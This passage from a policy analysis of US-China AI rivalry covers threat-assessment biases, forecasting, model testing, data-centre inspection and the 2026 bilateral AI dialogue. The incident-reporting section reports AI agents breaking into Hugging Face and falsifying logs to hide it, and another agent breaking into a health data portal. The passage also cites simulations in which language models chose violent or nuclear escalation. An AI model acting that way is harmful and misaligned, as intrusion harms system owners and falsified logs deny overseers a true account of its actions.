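The study acknowledges most of its limits. The military doesn't publish its secret requests, and those may be the important ones. The study did not count the requests in each category, because many were vague or covered several tasks, so the emphasis it reports on ships and satellites is a matter of judgement. Its findings are hard to check because the documents are no longer online and it doesn't identify them individually. Most importantly, a request does not show that anybody delivered a working product or that soldiers used it, whereas the Admiralty in 1909 could expect a keel to become a ship.

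Still, the documents are evidence about military use of AI, which benchmark scores don't measure. The paper reasonably concludes that American companies can have the best models without the American military being better than China's at using AI.

### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

American officials often talk as if the United States and China were racing towards the same goal. President Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies this, as does the commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project. In April 2026 the House committee on China held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

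Chan testified at that hearing that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He said they see AI as a general-purpose technology to put into factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. The 2017 plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative both focus on this. China is instead racing to make models cheaper to run, get more people using them, and build them into robots and cars. The latest Five-Year Plan makes robotics a major priority.

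Spending figures support Chan's view. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four biggest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything depended on compute and AGI. Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, which Beijing would probably not allow if it expected AGI to bring lasting dominance.

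But Chan says China is on a different path both because Beijing prefers it and because Chinese companies lack the chips and capital to do anything else. To the extent that the second reason explains it, China's aims could change when its supply of chips does. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China to make chips without foreign help. In 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41% of the country's AI chip market, where Nvidia once had 90% or more. An American analyst can't tell from the factories whether those chips will run robots and hospital software or train a very large model.

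China's chip programme, which hawks in Washington will now cite as proof of China's ambition, is partly a response to American export controls. China had wanted its own semiconductor industry for decades, but Chan thinks the controls, first under Trump and then under Biden, made Chinese leaders treat it as urgent. He also thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term.

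CNAS considered four interpretations of China's aims and found that the truth was probably a messy mixture of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not yet the "North Star" for Chinese AI researchers that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl, who led policy at the Pentagon under Biden, rejects the idea of a single contest.

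Part of the disagreement comes from reading company statements as state policy. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI, but Americans who take this as Chinese policy make the same mistake that Chinese researchers made about DeepMind. The American mistake is more excusable because the Chinese state has more power over its companies. Another part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "leader". The intelligence agencies claim that China wants to replace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030. This is consistent with Chan's testimony if leading means having the most factories, hospitals and soldiers that use AI. It conflicts with his testimony only if leading means reaching AGI first, which the agencies did not say.

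The evidence so far better supports Chan's account of what Beijing has been doing. It is much less certain what Beijing would do if it had plentiful chips or saw an American laboratory come close to AGI. Signs of a change would include state funding for one enormous training run, chips diverted to it from ordinary users, and the best Chinese laboratories no longer publishing their models.

### Governments without leading models

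Most governments have no frontier model and no realistic hope of building one soon. When an American or Chinese company releases a new model, they have to ask whether they will be able to use it, what it will cost and who could cut off their access.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration alarmed many other governments by publishing a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of advanced chips that most of them could buy. The capped group included India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. The remote-access rules of November 2026 again affect countries that are not the main target. Data centres abroad must identify the final users when they serve companies from China and certain other countries, and SANA reports new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia,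 Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

For such countries, a strong Chinese open-weight model is partly good news. Once they have downloaded it, nobody can switch it off, and using Chinese models can cost as little as a seventeenth as much as using comparable American ones, according to Huxiu's translation of Remler. Chan describes developers from Japan to Africa building on Chinese models, and Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent selling cloud services in emerging markets. But a country that wants to run a large model for millions of people still depends on others for chips.

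**Britain** comes closest to the American view, and its AI Security Institute worked with the Americans on Kimi K3. But its government's January 2025 plan was mostly about economic dependence. It called for Britain to be an AI maker rather than an AI taker, and for twenty times more public computing power by 2030. Good testers give Britain some influence over models it doesn't own, as long as the companies keep giving them access.

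**The European Union** has treated AI mainly as a matter for law and industrial policy. Its AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, because member states are responsible for defence. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Italy's privacy regulator had by then blocked DeepSeek's app over concerns about personal data rather than Chinese power. European companies have been less wary of Chinese AI. BMW, for example, arranged to put Alibaba's Qwen into cars it makes in China.

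**India** responded to R1 in three ways within about a week. Its finance ministry told staff not to use AI tools on office devices, whether American ones such as ChatGPT or Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, for fear of leaking confidential papers. The technology minister said that India would build its own model and would also host DeepSeek's on Indian servers, although Indian and Chinese troops had killed each other on the border less than five years before. Indian officials apparently considered a Chinese model safe enough if it ran on computers they controlled.

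**Russia** is the exception because President Vladimir Putin spoke early about AI as a source of world power. He told students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly. Russia then fell well behind, and Western sanctions after 2022 made it hard to buy chips. At the end of 2024, Putin told his government and Sberbank, the country's largest bank, to work with China on AI. Russia can now hope to share in Chinese advances, though China will largely set the terms. American advances threaten Russia, which has few means of matching them except in drone warfare, where it has more experience than either the United States or China.

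**The Gulf states** have used their money and energy to gain a place in the AI industry. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, after G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a very large data centre campus there. This gives the UAE access to the best chips, and gives Washington a say in who else may use them. It also changed the country's military position in a way its rulers may not have fully considered. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, hitting both countries because they hosted an American company's computers.

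## Why assessments are biased and what can correct them

Random mistakes in judging a rival's AI tend to cancel out when many analysts make estimates. A bias shifts estimates in the same direction each time, so adding more analysts who share it does not help.

### Worst cases and mirror images

Military planners have to prepare for bad outcomes, and their careers usually suffer more if they miss a threat than if they exaggerate one. Worst-case planning therefore pushes estimates of a rival upwards, and the effect grows with each estimate that goes into a judgement. Suppose a planner has to judge how good a Chinese hacking model is, how many copies China can run, how many trained operators it has and how many American networks are open to attack. For each, he picks a cautious figure that is twice the most likely one and has only a one-in-ten chance of being too low. Multiplied together, the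 four figures give a threat 16 times the most likely one. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them will turn out that bad is one in 10,000.

Planners also tend to underestimate their own side's strength, because they know about its broken equipment and missed deadlines. If each of two equal rivals overrates the other by half and underrates itself by a fifth, each will think the other is nearly twice as strong as itself.

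Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival wants what one's own side wants. Americans who think AGI would decide everything often assume that Beijing is racing to build it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives several reasons to doubt this. China's latest Five-Year Plan says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a state project to build AGI would require. Some leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao and Zhu Songchun, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world, so they would not expect to reach it by training ever larger language models.

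This mirror-imaging overstates China's effort on AGI and may understate its effort on robots and factories. But published plans would not mention a secret project, and some of China's computing power is hard to see. Chris Miller, who writes about the chip industry, estimated in November 2026 that foreign data centres and smuggled chips might supply half or more of China's computing power.

Accusing others of mirror-imaging doesn't guarantee a more accurate assessment. Team B made that accusation in 1976, but its own view of Soviet aims was too alarming. Critics of the AGI race now make the same accusation and reach a calmer view of China's aims.

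### Budgets, companies and the race narrative

AI companies have an interest in high estimates of a rival's strength, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

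Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu and colleagues studied such claims in *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper of April 2026. Much of the Transformer article, which one of them wrote, draws on that paper. Their method is historical: they traced how technology companies had used the idea of a race with China, and what the companies wanted from government when they used it. The same argument turned up in support of very different requests:

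- In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money. One official later decided it was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would put America behind China.
- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".
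- OpenAI's advice on the White House's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of data centres, government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules.

Companies use the AI race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip export controls so that China doesn't build powerful AI first, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

This research shows that companies used the argument and often stood to gain from it, but it can't show how far the argument changed any official's estimate of China. The official who recognised a sales pitch evidently discounted it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also accept that some people making the argument believe it. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, calls the arms race story "a critical asset for US AI firms" in *AI Arms Race 2.0*, but this describes the firms' motive rather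 than the story's effect. Critics have funders too, and Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has also funded CSET and RAND and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

Governments depend on AI companies for technical information, which can bias their estimates in either direction. A company raising money has reason to exaggerate what its models and its rivals' models can do, while one that wants to avoid regulation or sell to China has reason to play down the danger.

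Analysts can also depend on the companies' products. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the account of the current state of AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, their paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank. That account relies on Anthropic's own description of Claude Mythos Preview and concludes that one private firm can now produce offensive cyber capability on a scale that states cannot. The conclusion may be right, but it isn't independent support for what Anthropic says.

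AI models used in these assessments may add their own biases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most chose violent or nuclear options in rare cases. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but a 2025 study of 12 later models had similar results.

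### The wish to show that export controls work

Officials who designed chip controls would like to see Chinese companies struggling, which encourages low estimates of what those companies can do. They also need China to look dangerous enough to justify the controls. They can reconcile these aims by treating every weak Chinese model as proof that the controls work and every strong one as proof that the controls need tightening.

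Both sides of the argument can also cite the same facts as support, as they did with DeepSeek's R1. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, and that it was "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An opponent of the controls could take the small number of orders as a sign that China no longer needs American chips. If Miller is right about foreign data centres, Chinese companies may instead have bought few chips because they could rent them.

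An official can guard against this bias by writing down in advance what would count as failure. For example, she might say that the controls have failed if Chinese factories make a certain number of advanced chips by a certain date.

### When underestimating costs more

Some people defend high estimates on the ground that underrating a rival can lose a war, while overrating it only wastes money. There is a simple rule for how far this justifies planning above the middle estimate:

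chance that the plan is sufficient = cost of underestimating ÷ (cost of underestimating + cost of overestimating)

Suppose a rival has between 0 and 100 units of some capability, with every amount equally likely. If each unit of underestimation does three times as much harm as each unit of overestimation, the government should plan for 75 units, which has a 75% chance of being enough. If underestimation does nine times as much harm per unit, the government should plan for 90.

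This is a reason for leaders to plan high, but not for analysts to report high. If the analysts have already added 25 units as a safety margin and report a range of 25 to 125, leaders who apply the rule again will plan for 100, the most the rival could have. The argument about wasted money also leaves out whatever the rival builds in response to an overestimate.

Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty between the world wars as a warning against trusting an adversary. But by their own account, the other countries knew about the violations and lacked the will to act, so better estimates would not have helped much. The Soviet Union's 1949 atomic test and 1960s missile build-up are better examples of underestimation.

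The harm from underestimating a rival's AI depends on how quickly a government can recover from the mistake. If engineers can repair networks within weeks of learning what the rival's model can do, a low estimate does limited damage. If repairs take years, it may be sensible to plan for the 90th-percentile estimate of the rival's capabilities.

### Rival teams, probabilities and scores

A second team of analysts can expose an assumption that the first team didn't know it was making. Team B's members were chosen for their views, so the team provided little new information when it confirmed those views. It would be better to give analysts with different views the same evidence, then ask each team which future events would prove it wrong. Even well-chosen teams will share errors if all their evidence comes from the same few companies.

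Stating probabilities as numbers exposes disagreements among analysts before an estimate reaches its readers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of their leaders, asked afterwards what odds they had in mind, the answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Analysts should also say how good their evidence is, since a 60% estimate based on test results is less likely to change next month than one based on a rumour.

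A stated probability does little to discipline an analyst unless somebody checks it afterwards. One method is the Brier score:

score = (probability given − result)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. An analyst who gives an 80% chance that a Chinese model will pass a certain test by June scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. An analyst whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time will average 0.16 on them.

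AI suits this method better than battleships did, because many forecasts can be checked within months, as new models come out. Twenty forecasts can be enough to raise serious doubts about an analyst's confidence. If an analyst says 80% each time and is right only 12 times, the result is worse than chance would usually produce. An analyst whose 80% forecasts were accurate would do that badly only about 3% of the time, assuming the forecasts are independent.

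Forecasting scores are less useful for the questions that matter most in a war, such as whether China would use AI to attack Taiwan, because there are too few outcomes to score. A useful warning can also look wrong if it led the government to prevent the event. And an agency that rewards good scores may come to ask more questions about benchmarks, which are easy to settle, and fewer about what armies can do with the models.

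### Testing models and reporting incidents

Government tests reduce reliance on what companies say about their own models, but government testers can have interests too. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so when it evaluates Chinese models it is partly judging its own department's work. Working with Britain's AISI, as it did on Kimi K3, partly corrects for this.

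Rivals could share testing methods without sharing their models. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying in November that he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Common methods would make it harder for either side to dismiss a result as propaganda. But each side would probably keep its best hacking tests secret, since those tests show which attacks it knows about.

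Notifying a rival of incidents addresses a narrower error, mistaking an accident for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might prompt a call. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought that news of an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

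Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A government also can't report an incident its companies haven't noticed. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July. A week's delay might be far too long in a crisis between armed states.

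The country receiving the call would also have to decide whether to believe it, because a government that had attacked on purpose could claim it was an accident. Technical records would help if that country could check them, but they might reveal how a model works or where a network is weak. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protect such information.

### Inspecting data centres

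Inspections could correct estimates of how much computing power a rival has and how the rival is using it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states seldom allow enough inspection. Inspectors need to see enough to prove that a state is complying with an agreement, but what they see may also help their own government attack that state. The plans of a data centre, for instance, might show a saboteur which power line or cooling system to hit.

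The following numbers are invented:

| What inspectors may do | Chance of catching a violation | Added chance that an attack would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Look from satellites | 20% | 0% |
| Visit buildings and count chips | 60% | 5% |
| Examine the models and the work in progress | 95% | 30% |

Suppose each state will sign an agreement only if it has at least a 70% chance of catching the other cheating and its own vulnerability rises by no more than 10%. None of the three arrangements meets both conditions, so the states don't sign, even though both would prefer an agreement. A new method that gave each state a 75% chance of catching cheating and raised its vulnerability by 5% would make an agreement possible.

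AI makes this trade-off worse. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI's military and civilian uses look alike and are spread across much of the economy, so inspectors would see many secrets unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear technology is easier to control because it is used in a small part of the economy and needs distinctive equipment.

Fujimoto and Benz give a nuclear example of a good compromise. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Nothing comparable can yet show what an AI model might do, and the methods for studying models' inner workings aren't reliable enough to convince everyone.

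Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on verification, propose building inspection into AI chips. Each chip would carry an extra processor that could confirm certain facts about how its owner had used it, without revealing everything to inspectors. Rivals who didn't trust each other's hardware could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. An international body would keep a register of chips and data centres, monitor the factories and take random chips apart.

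They suggest examining about one chip in a thousand. If the examination always detects tampering, the chance of catching at least one of n altered chips is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 10% for 100 altered chips, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Random checks are therefore quite good at catching a state that alters enough chips to train a large model in secret, but nearly useless against the theft of a finished model, which Aarne and Petrie say might require tampering with only one device. Chips made before the scheme began would also need tracking.

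Dodge and Hochberg reject arms control for AI altogether. They argue that treaties that count and cap weapons don't suit AI because it is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, skilled people and electricity. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change an inspector could see. They consider real verification "almost impossible" with an adversary and expect China to cheat while Americans obey the rules. They want the United States to deny its rivals chips and move as fast as it can.

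Opponents of a cap are right that limiting the number of models would be meaningless. Their case against capping chips is weaker, because a government that wants to deny a rival chips also has to find out where the chips go. Their own examples show how hard this is: Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Denial does have the advantage of not requiring China's permission to inspect buildings there. Even if China would break any cap, that isn't a reason to reject sharing test methods or reporting accidents, since neither limits what either country builds.

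### The US-China AI dialogue

The two governments chose this more modest kind of cooperation in September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that they had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel to communicate about incidents.

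*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "by November 2026". The Chinese text called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, so the American title doesn't mean the talks cover only machines far cleverer than people.

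China and the United States also described the purpose of their AI dialogue differently. China's Foreign Ministry called it an "important pathway" for global governance of AI and wanted the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent spoke of specific dangers, such as AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In November, Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

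InfoCom, a Greek technology magazine, pointed out in September that the White House had given no starting date for the incident channel and hadn't said which incidents would trigger it or what each side would have to share. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up. The channel would also do nothing for countries outside it, such as Australia, which said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

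Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. In the more general Chinese version, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has said which actions count as major or how it would check the other's compliance.

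The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next formal dialogue. Whether that meeting took place is unconfirmed. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen might count as an exchange under the White House's loose wording, but officials were planning the dialogue as a separate event.

The dialogue may also be vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. This gives it regular meetings and senior officials, but a quarrel over tariffs or minerals could interrupt it. According to Miller, the two countries ended the Shenzhen summit without extending their trade truce, which is due to expire in January 2027.
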